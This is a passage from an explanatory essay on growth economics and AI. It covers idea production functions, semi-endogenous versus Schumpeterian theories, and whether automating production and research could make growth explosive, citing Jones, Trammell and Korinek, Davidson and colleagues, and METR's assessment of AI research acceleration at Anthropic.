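In these models, full automation means automating every task. If 5% of tasks always stay with people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines instead take over the last task at some date, output becomes Y = BK and growth explodes as machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti also study an economy where the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it. They have built examples of this case with and without explosive growth, depending on the details.

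It could take a long time to find out which of these economies resembles the real one. If people did 19% of tasks in 2023 and that share keeps shrinking by 1.7% a year, it will reach 5% in about eighty years. Until then, growth from automation would look the same whether or not the last 5% could ever be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, all three economies grow at almost the same rate for 75 years.

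Trammell and Korinek doubt that any such remainder of human tasks would last. People have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could also do any new job people invented for themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu add that when σ is below one, the last human tasks are the most valuable ones to automate, so firms would have a very strong incentive to try.

Neither argument covers services that customers value because a person provides them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI. Bayesian Investor replies that an expanding industrial economy doesn't need such services. That may be true if growth means more factories, but GDP also counts services, weighted by what people spend on them. If people insist on human childcare at almost any price, it will take up a growing share of their spending and pull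 measured growth down. If they readily accept a substitute, human childcare could become like horses and sailboats, which people still pay for but which no longer limit growth.

The same distinction applies if machines can build other machines without help but can't make everything that people consume. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the number of machines can grow rapidly while consumption grows only as fast as labour-augmenting productivity, whenever the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in consumer goods is below one. If the elasticity is exactly one and machines have a quarter of the weight, 20% annual growth in machines raises consumption by 5% a year.

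### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Unlike machines, land cannot be produced. If land is essential to production, capital has diminishing returns even after full automation, and with fixed technology, growth must eventually stop. Automating production can then raise the level of output enormously, but it cannot raise the growth rate permanently.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land always earns 5% of income, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. With B = 1, output growth starts near 20% a year, then slows to 12% after capital has grown a thousandfold and 7% after it has grown a millionfold. Continued technical progress would make growth permanent. In this model, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by land's share of income, so TFP growth of 1% a year sustains 20% growth in output. Before full automation, when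 capital earns a third of income, the same progress sustains only 1.5%.

These results assume that an economy can always make do with less land per unit of output. If the elasticity is below one, a fixed input limits output, just as human tasks do. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not rising noticeably. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. Particular materials could run short earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of easily accessible copper, which a huge expansion of solar power would require.

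Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. They conclude that these limits would still allow growth above 30% a year if full automation came within about twenty years. They use the number of obstacles that have slowed growth in the past to estimate a roughly 40% chance that a new one would appear before growth became ten times faster, but they think the true probability is substantially lower.

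Even if very fast growth could happen, it might not last, because at 20% a year output rises a hundredfold in 25 years and a thousandfold in 38. Even Trammell and Korinek's larger estimate of the available sunlight would postpone the energy limit by only about nine years. Unless the economy learned to produce more from each unit of land and energy, two or three decades of extraordinary growth would end in a level effect. A hundredfold rise would still equal about 230 years of growth at 2%.

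## Why might more research raise the level of output but not its growth rate?

Solow's model takes the improvement of technology as given, though in practice much of it comes from research. If an economy doubles its number of researchers, technology will improve faster for a while, but economists disagree about whether the faster pace can last. Much of the disagreement concerns a single exponent, which describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones.

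### Everyone can use the same idea

Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Paul Romer made this point in a 1990 model, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates it with computers and software. A company needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but only one spreadsheet program, because all the workers can use the same code at once. If a population doubles while its stock of machines stays the same, each person has half as many machines to work with but just as many ideas.

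Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers and reusing the old blueprints. If the blueprints also improve, doubling the machines and workers more than doubles output. A larger population also has more potential researchers, whose discoveries everyone can use. Jones (1998) concludes in *Growth* that in models based on ideas, population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

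### The idea production function

The equation that links research to new ideas is called the idea production function:

dA/dt = ν × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, measured here by TFP, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- ν is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ shows how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers add twice as much in a year. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
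- φ shows how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, past discoveries have used up the easy ideas, which economists call fishing out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of TFP:

g = ν × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Romer assumed that φ is exactly 1, so A disappears from the right-hand side and growth depends only on the amount of research. If λ is also 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for good. In this theory, called fully endogenous growth theory, a constant research effort sustains constant growth.

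Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed this model to fit the historical data. In his version φ is below 1, so as A rises, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays constant only if the top of the fraction rises as fast as the bottom. When the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year, this means λn = (1−φ)g, or

g = λn/(1−φ)

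In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on how many there are. An economy with ten million researchers has a higher level of total factor productivity (TFP) than an otherwise identical one with a million, but if the number of researchers rises at the same rate in both, the two economies eventually grow at the same rate.

Ideas can get harder to find in this sense even when past discoveries help researchers make new ones. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples. Each researcher adds twice as much per year, but that addition is half as big relative to the stock.

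The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as more people go into research, but not forever unless machines become researchers too. Better education doesn't remove this limit. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, someone with twenty years of schooling is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The same twenty years would make the next generation no more productive than this one, so schooling raises the level of research quality but not its growth rate. Lucas's 1988 model avoids this conclusion by assuming that people whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill learn twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence for that assumption.

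### What happens when the number of researchers doubles?

For the American economy, Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and 1−φ at 3.1, so φ is −2.1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the second number. With these values, if TFP doubled, the same researchers would raise it only 12% as fast as before. To keep TFP growing at 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year, doubling about every 22 years.

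Now suppose the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then continues to grow by 3.1% a year. The table compares this economy with one in which Romer's assumption holds and the number of researchers is constant before and after the doubling. In both economies, TFP grew by 1% a year beforehand.

| Years after doubling | TFP growth, φ = −2.1 | TFP above old path, φ = −2.1 | TFP growth, φ = 1 | TFP above old path, φ = 1 |
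|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.58% | 8% | 2% | 11% |
| 25 | 1.30% | 15% | 2% | 28% |
| 50 | 1.12% | 21% | 2% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.02% | 24% | 2% | 172% |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 25% | 2% | no limit |

*Growth compounds continuously.*

Growth doubles at first in both economies. When φ is −2.1, growth then falls back towards 1%, and TFP ends up 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as high as it would have been. Doubling the number of researchers gives the economy as many as it would otherwise have had 22 years later. TFP is also eventually 22 years ahead of where it would have been, which at 1% growth makes it 25% higher.

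The equation for g also determines how quickly growth slows down. Suppose TFP is still 1% below the path it is heading for. Because g varies with 1/A^3.1, growth is about 3.1% higher than normal, or 1.031% a year instead of 1%. The extra 0.031 percentage points close 3.1% of the remaining gap in a year. In general, the gap closes at a rate of

(1−φ) × g

where g is the long-run growth rate. A gap that shrinks by 3.1% a year halves in 0.693/0.031, or about 22 years, and the excess growth halves with it. This rule is accurate only near the new path. Further away, growth slows more quickly, and by a formula that Jones derives, the first fall from 2% to 1.5% takes 13 years.

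In Solow's model, with a weight of one quarter on capital, output would be about 35% higher once investment had caught up. The output lost by moving workers into research would be small by comparison. *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) finds that scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) averaged 0.67% of American workers between 1950 and 2000. Doubling their number would have taken less than 1% of workers away from other jobs.

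Both the size and the duration of the effect depend heavily on φ. If 1−φ were 0.2 instead of 3.1, the same doubling would eventually multiply TFP by 32, and growth would still be 1.8% after fifty years. That is mathematically a level effect, but it would outlast everyone alive at the time of the doubling. Romer's permanent growth effect is the limiting case in which 1−φ reaches zero and growth never slows.

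The value of λ, by contrast, mainly affects the timing. If TFP grows steadily at 1% while research grows at 3.1%, those rates determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ. With λ at 0.5, for example, 1−φ would have to be 1.55. Doubling research would then raise TFP growth to only 1.4% at first. Near the new path, the extra growth would take 45 years to halve, but TFP would still end up 25% higher than without the doubling. A λ well below 1 is plausible. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research effort.

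### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

In Romer's model, growth rises whenever research effort does. Jones argued in 1995 that the history of industrialized economies contradicts this. The number of American scientists and engineers in R&D had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. With φ and λ both at 1, as in Romer's model, TFP growth should have increased fivefold too, but it didn't increase at all. Ha and Howitt accept that this evidence refuted the first generation of models, though they disagree with Jones about most of its implications.

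Bloom and colleagues looked for the same pattern in individual technologies. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and tracked how it changed over several decades.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as at the beginning. Assuming λ is 1, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by then if φ had also been 1. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, and dividing that by the 35% growth rate of chip density gives 0.2 for 1−φ.

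Chips have the lowest value of 1−φ among the cases because they improved so quickly, even though the research needed for them doubled about every ten years. For corn and soybeans, 1−φ is around 6 or 7, and for the whole American economy it is about 3. The study also covers cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and data on individual firms. Jones reports that ideas became harder to find essentially everywhere he and his co-authors looked.

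The direction of these results is more certain than the estimate of 3.1 for 1−φ. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research because they mostly leave out the effort of starting new firms. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true value of 1−φ would be lower. It's also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research belongs in an estimate for the United States, which benefits from ideas from all over the world. *Estimating Idea Production* mentions another meta-analysis, which found that returns to the existing stock of ideas diminish only weakly. That suggests a φ much closer to 1 than the −2.1 implied by the 3.1 estimate. But these studies measure new ideas in different ways, including by counting patents, and their estimates may not apply to TFP.

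Another possibility is that researchers find as many good ideas as ever but fewer of them reach the market. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. TFP reflects only the ideas that firms use, so difficulty selling new products would look like a fall in research productivity. This could explain part of the result for the whole economy, but it doesn't explain Moore's law well, because there Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself.

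### Research spread over more products

Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and other economists responded to Jones's 1995 argument with a second generation of fully endogenous theories. They kept Romer's assumption that φ is 1 and argued that growth had not accelerated because people introduce more products as an economy grows, which spreads the additional researchers over more projects. Growth then depends on the amount of research per product.

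In an economy with 1,000 products and 10,000 researchers, each product has ten researchers. If the population doubles, the economy will have 2,000 products and 20,000 researchers. There are still ten researchers per product, so the growth rate doesn't change. But if the population stays the same and the share doing research doubles, each product has twenty researchers. With λ at 1, the growth rate then doubles permanently.

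In these theories, often called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, a growing number of researchers therefore need not speed up growth, just as in Jones's theory. But a larger research share has a different effect. Doubling the share of the workforce in research raises TFP by 25% in the example of Jones's theory above, while in the Schumpeterian theories it raises the growth rate for as long as the larger share lasts. If the population stops growing, growth eventually stops too in Jones's theory, but in the Schumpeterian theories it continues as long as the research share doesn't fall.

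Jones calls the Schumpeterian result a "double knife-edge" because it needs two conditions to hold exactly. The number of products has to rise in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, research per product increases forever and growth keeps accelerating. φ also has to equal 1. If it is even slightly lower, constant research per product can't sustain growth. Semi-endogenous theory has its own requirement, that the population grow at a constant rate, but Jones considers this more natural because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

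Ha and Howitt answer the objection by citing a study of 41 countries between 1981 and 1997 that estimated φ at almost exactly 1. They also cite Christopher Laincz and Peretto, who used R&D staff per business establishment as a stand-in for research per product. Their results for 1964 to 2001 agreed with the theory's prediction that research per product does not rise when growth is steady.

The case studies by Bloom and colleagues, done partly to test the theory, are harder to reconcile with it. If φ were 1 within each product line, a constant number of chip researchers should have kept chip density growing at a constant rate. Research productivity also fell in the data on individual firms, which cover a much wider range of products. This weakens the objection that chips and corn are old products and that newer ones may still be easy to improve.

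### Which theory fits the data better?

The two theories make different predictions about American growth since 1950. According to semi-endogenous theory, if the number of researchers grows more slowly, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) should eventually slow too. In the Schumpeterian theories, TFP growth should stay the same as long as the share of resources spent on research is constant.

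Ha and Howitt compared these predictions with data for 1950 to 2000. The growth rate of the number of R&D scientists and engineers fell to less than a third of its initial value, but TFP growth had no overall trend. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP every year from 1957. Both facts favour the Schumpeterian theories. They also used a cointegration test, which checks whether two series that drift over time keep a stable relationship. They did not find the stable relationship between TFP and research effort that semi-endogenous theory requires, but they did find one between GDP and R&D spending.

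Ha and Howitt also estimated both models on data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used them to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice the other model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

These results have weaknesses, several of which Ha and Howitt point out. Neither model fitted the full period much better than a straight line. When they left out research on defence and space, growth in the number of researchers no longer slowed noticeably, and R&D spending rose as a share of GDP. Both trends favour semi-endogenous theory, though the cointegration and forecasting tests still went against it. Fifty years may also be too short a period. If an economy takes decades to adjust to a change in research, TFP growth could hold up long after growth in the number of researchers slows. Ha and Howitt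 reply that with lags that long, semi-endogenous theory's long-run predictions would matter little for policy, and economists couldn't test them with the available data.

Their data also end during a productivity boom. American productivity growth slowed from about 2003, a few years after the last of their forecasts. This weakens the argument that the predicted slowdown had never come, but it doesn't prove that the semi-endogenous model was right, since the slowdown could have had other causes.

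Other tests also favoured the Schumpeterian side. *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* found semi-endogenous theory inconsistent with a century of data on innovation and product variety in rich OECD countries. *R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth* offers less decisive evidence for the same side from American manufacturing industries. Tax credits for R&D had a long-lasting effect on growth, while more generous direct subsidies raised it only in the short run. The paper interprets this as support for fully endogenous theory, but it describes the effect of R&D policy as "persistent, if not permanent". The effect would also be persistent in Jones's theory, with a half-life of 22 years.

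More recent work has mostly reached the opposite conclusion. Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, built a general model that contains the competing theories as special cases and tested them on American data for 1953 to 2018, a period that includes the slowdown. The results were evidence against the fully endogenous theories but compatible with several others, including the semi-endogenous one, and they consistently showed signs of fishing out. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (not the similarly titled OECD study), reviewed the earlier tests and added new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Herzer's and Kruse-Andersen's work as evidence that semi-endogenous theory fits recent data better than its rivals.

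Semi-endogenous theory currently has the stronger case, mainly because the longer data series and the studies of individual technologies both support it. But the tests on whole economies still rely on a few decades of slowly changing numbers, and their conclusion changed when eighteen years of data were added. An earlier version of Kruse-Andersen's paper, also called *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, used data up to 2014 to forecast that American output per worker would grow by between zero and 1.1% a year in the long run. The top of that range is about half the historical rate.

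## What changes if AI automates research while people still make most goods?

Semi-endogenous theory predicts slower growth in the long run because the number of researchers cannot rise faster than the population forever. AI could remove that limit, since companies can build machine researchers. The effect on growth would depend on how much research the machines take over and whether new ideas make them more numerous or more capable.

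### When people still do part of the research

Like production, research consists of tasks, and some are easier to automate than others. AI can propose thousands of drug molecules in an afternoon, but someone still has to make them and test them on patients. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is below one, the tasks left to people are weak links that limit the speed of research.

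Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies this argument to AI companies. Suppose their staff spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to try. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and get twice as much done, which is the most that any improvement in coding could achieve. Kwa treats the remaining work as a strict bottleneck, with σ at zero, and some of his colleagues disagree. At σ = 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for automation would give a fourfold increase.

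With 1−φ at 3.1, the two increases would eventually raise TFP by 25% and 56% respectively, without permanently raising its growth rate. For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep taking over research tasks. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, research effort grows by 2% a year with no additional researchers. TFP then grows by 2/3.1 = 0.65% a year. To sustain 1% TFP growth, the human share would have to shrink by 1.55% a year.

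### Why research adds little by 2030

Korinek and colleagues include research in their scenarios for 2030 and find that it contributes very little. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Research gets the same share of GDP in both cases, so research input is also 32% higher, or 0.28 on a logarithmic scale. If the increase is permanent, the stock of ideas eventually rises by about a third as much:

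0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098

or 10%. By 2030, however, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher. A third more research raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to about 2.2% a year, and research input reaches that level only at the end of the scenario.

The paper leaves out some feedbacks. In its model, new ideas make people more productive but don't automate tasks or improve AI. The assumed path for AI's productivity already includes any gains from AI improving itself, so additional research cannot speed them up. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, and physical tasks continue to limit research. Korinek and colleagues therefore call the effects they find "likely a lower bound".

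Another reason to expect a larger effect is that AI helps research in this model only by increasing its budget. If AI is more useful in research than in the average job, the model leaves out the extra benefit. Trammell and Korinek cite a study in which scientists and researchers were more exposed to language models than any of the ten other groups of occupations.

### When machines do all the research

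To see what full automation of research would do, it helps to measure ideas (A) by how much they raise output per worker. If labour earns 60% of income, a 0.6% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by 1%, once investment has caught up. The exponent that describes how quickly ideas get harder to find shrinks in the same proportion, from 3.1 to 0.6 × 3.1 = 1.86. Call this number b. With λ at 1, the growth rate of ideas (g) can stay constant only if research effort (R) grows b times as fast as A:

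growth rate of R = b × g

When people do the research and a constant share of the population works in it, R grows at the same rate as the population, n. Then n = bg, and

g = n/b

Now let machines replace the researchers while people remain essential for making goods. Output is roughly proportional to A × L, so it grows at g + n, and capital grows with it. If a constant share of capital consists of research machines, R also grows at g + n. Then g + n = bg, and

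g = n/(b−1)

Growth is faster because new ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more research machines. It doesn't hire more human researchers in the same way, because their pay rises along with everyone else's. An economy that is twice as productive can spend twice as much on research, but each researcher also costs twice as much.

New ideas may also improve the research machines themselves. If each 1% rise in A makes every machine 1% better at research, R grows at 2g + n. Then 2g + n = bg, and

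g = n/(b−2)

At b = 1.86, the last denominator is −0.14, and no constant positive growth rate satisfies the equation. Research effort always grows faster than needed to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the growth rate keeps rising. Growth is explosive even though people are still essential to making goods.

| Who does the research | Formula | b = 1.86 | b = 2.07 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
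| People | n/b | 0.54n | 0.48n | 0.33n |
| Machines of fixed quality | n/(b−1) | 1.16n | 0.94n | 0.5n |
| Machines that new ideas improve | n/(b−2) | explosive | 15n | n |

*Long-run growth in output per person.*

A very small increase in b would eliminate the explosive result. If labour earns two thirds of income instead of 60%, b rises from 1.86 to 2.07, and improving machines produce steady growth of 15n, where n is the growth rate of the labour force. That would be 5% a year if the labour force grows by 0.33% a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume. At b = 3, growth would be only 0.33% a year. The evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find is much too imprecise to distinguish 1.86 from 2.07.

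If the population stops growing (n = 0), output growth fades towards zero whether people or machines of fixed quality do the research, although output never stops rising. If the machines improve and b is 1.86, growth still explodes, because their improvement makes up for the missing population growth.

With n at 0.33%, replacing human researchers with machines of fixed quality raises long-run growth in output per person from 0.18% to 0.38% a year. This is a lasting increase in the growth rate, but both rates are far below the 1.67% that Korinek and colleagues use for the economy without AI. Sustaining their rate would require research to take up a growing share of GDP, which cannot continue forever.

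### The decades before the long run

These long-run rates are a poor guide to the next few decades. Suppose a sudden expansion of research raises growth in output per person to 5% a year. The table shows what happens next if b is 1.86, the population grows by 0.33% a year and research keeps a constant share of the economy's resources.

| Years after the expansion | People | Machines of fixed quality | Machines that new ideas improve |
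|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 41% |
| Eventually | 0.18% | 0.38% | infinite in year 117 |

*Growth compounds continuously, and capital adjusts to output immediately.*

With machines of fixed quality, growth stays above 1.67% for about 55 years, compared with 23 years if the additional researchers are people. In the explosive economy, the growth rate rises by only about half a percentage point in the first ten years.

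A large expansion of research is plausible if machines can do all of it. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI software as capable and efficient as the human brain could run about 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. After five more years at that pace, a tenth of the capacity could support 64 million virtual researchers alongside the 10 million people. At b = 1.86, having 7.4 times as many researchers would eventually almost triple output per worker, even without feedback from higher output to research. This is a level effect equal to about 65 years of growth at 1.67%.

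### Why economists reach opposite conclusions

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research may not transform growth unless machines also take over production. They assume that capital replaces researchers but that new ideas don't directly improve the research machines. They also use b = 3, because they apply Bloom and colleagues' estimate without converting it from TFP. Under these assumptions, automating research raises the long-run growth rate from n/3 to n/2. With the conversion, the rate would rise from 0.54n to 1.16n, which is still modest when the population grows slowly.

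They also give reasons why b might be lower for machines. Human researchers can share their thoughts only slowly, while a company can combine more computing power into one larger AI system. The average researcher may also become less able as a larger share of the population goes into research, but a company can copy its best model. A study by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for this decline in ability implies a b of about 1.7 instead of 3. Machines of fixed quality would then give long-run growth of 1.5n, and machines that improve would make growth explosive.

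Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating research can make growth explosive. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one can make research in others more productive. Once machines do research, two feedback loops appear. In the technological loop, better technology improves research in all the connected sectors. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to finding ideas.

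The three formulas above are a one-sector version of this condition. The economic and technological loops each contribute one g to the growth of research effort. Their combined strength of 2 exceeds b when b is 1.86 but not when it is 2.07. In money terms, growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026).

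Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research and add 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite at a definite date.

An example shows how 5% automation could make a difference. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI software adds 1% to the effort going into software research, but b for software is 1.1. With a fixed set of computer chips, software progress gradually slows. It would stay steady if chips improved by 0.1% for each 1% improvement in software, because better chips can run more AI researchers.

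Now suppose AI has a weight of 5% in chip research, where Bloom and colleagues' data imply that b is only 0.2. If chips improve by h% for each 1% improvement in software, steady progress requires 0.2h = 0.05(1 + h), so h is 0.33. That is more than three times the chip improvement needed for steady progress in software, so progress in both accelerates.

The date of a singularity depends on how fast progress is at the start. If other inputs stay fixed, it arrives after

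1/(excess feedback × initial growth rate)

years, where excess feedback is the amount by which the loops exceed b. With an excess of 0.14 and initial growth of 5%, as in the one-sector economy without population growth, the wait is 143 years. Software improves much faster. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69% in efficiency. With an excess of 0.2, a loop that started at this rate would reach a singularity in about seven years.

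Davidson and colleagues also add bottlenecks, and find that their result still holds if machines take over tasks fast enough. The same condition applies to partly automated research, where effort keeps growing only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. A reader who expects people to keep doing some research tasks for a long time can therefore accept their mathematics and still doubt the six-year figure.

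Other economists use different assumptions and find explosive growth unlikely. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, use American data to simulate three ways AI could help researchers. They find explosive growth only under very specific combinations of parameters and conclude that it is not imminent. But they set aside artificial general intelligence, which they call science fiction, so their result is weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do every research task.

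Some fully endogenous theories also predict little or no acceleration. In many Schumpeterian models, a company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until someone makes a better one. Faster research shortens that period, which makes invention less attractive and can cancel the gain from cheaper researchers. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research even lowers growth. In that model, inventions need two stages of work, and speeding up one stage reduces the reward for completing the other. Private incentives could slow research in these ways, though a government could still choose to pay for more of it.

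### Can software improve itself without more computers?

The fastest proposed feedback loop requires no new factories. If AI can do all the research on AI software, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Research effort then grows only because the software improves, so the loop accelerates if b for software is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers working on it. Software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a b below 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing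 more chips. These estimates are judgements that rest partly on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they don't independently support the six-year result.

An important objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

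If computing power stays fixed, ten times as much research labour speeds up progress only 3.5 times. A 1% improvement in software then adds just 0.55% to research effort, so the loop accelerates only if b is below 0.55. At b = 0.8, software progress would accelerate without the computing bottleneck but slow down with it.

Counting computing power as a research input also changes how we interpret the historical evidence. If past software progress relied on a growing supply of chips as well as more researchers, total research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true value of b is higher than estimates based on researchers alone. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimates for software leave out other inputs.

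Forethought has examined this problem, along with the months it takes to train a new AI system, and argues that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For instance, more efficient software might let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. In the economic loop, higher output can also pay for more chips. But the speed of that loop depends on how quickly factories and power stations are built, so it could be much slower than a loop that runs on software alone.

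Data could become a bottleneck too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that after language models have learned from the internet, further progress may require information about how people do their jobs. If researchers need data from real economic activity, research can advance only as fast as the economy produces that data.

### Could a million researchers work at once?

Copying a research team doesn't double its discoveries the way copying a factory can double a company's output, because a second team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing new. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave out this limit. In these models, each additional researcher can contribute less than the one before, but enough researchers could still produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this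 implausible, since no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

Some steps in research have to follow others. In an AI training run, for example, some calculations need the results of earlier ones, and adding more chips of the same speed cannot remove that wait. Large teams also have to divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and his examples include accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

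If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard results still hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, only later. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential progress, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Individual AI systems can also become more intelligent, so progress doesn't have to come only from adding more of them. AI researchers might eventually think in more varied ways than human teams, although copies of today's models tend to share the same biases.

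This objection affects the timing of Davidson and colleagues' result more than its direction. Trends from a period when research teams grew fairly slowly cannot show how well a million AI researchers would work together. Trammell proposes giving AI teams of increasing size the same research problem and measuring when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. He says hardly anyone has studied the question.

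### Faster AI progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

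The main estimate is that an index of test results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli argues that computing power for research experiments also matters. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas, and counting those chips brings AI's direct share below half. The additional chips would then be part of a feedback loop that AI started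 but that needs hardware as well as software.

Even if AI alone doubled the pace of progress, that would not show that progress will keep accelerating, because a one-time doubling of research effort would look the same at first. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year would be long enough to see another large increase in speed, but too short to tell whether it could last.

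Progress in AI models is also different from growth in output. A higher test score adds to GDP only when firms use the better model to produce something more cheaply or to make something new. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work that people did before AI, and that firms used it for about 10% of the work it could affect. AI therefore did only about 1.4% of the total. In their middle scenario, it reduces the cost of that work by 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, which raises TFP by

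0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003

or 0.3%. If better models doubled the saving to 0.70 without spreading to more work, the total gain in TFP would still be only 0.6%. The effect on output could become much larger as firms adopt AI more widely, or if automated research leads to better medicines, materials and robots, but an index of AI test scores measures none of these.

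## What happens if AI automates both production and research?

If machines both make goods and do research, two feedback loops combine. Each year, the economy uses part of its output to build new machines. Some produce goods, and others produce ideas that make all machines more productive, so the economy can build even more machines the next year.

If AI automates only research, the outcome depends on b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if b is 1.86 and settles down if it is 2.07, and economists cannot measure b precisely enough to tell which will happen. If AI also automates production, the outcome depends much less on b and mainly on whether machines can do everything.

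### Why harder ideas don't stop the acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu describe a fully automated economy with the equation

Y = A × K^β

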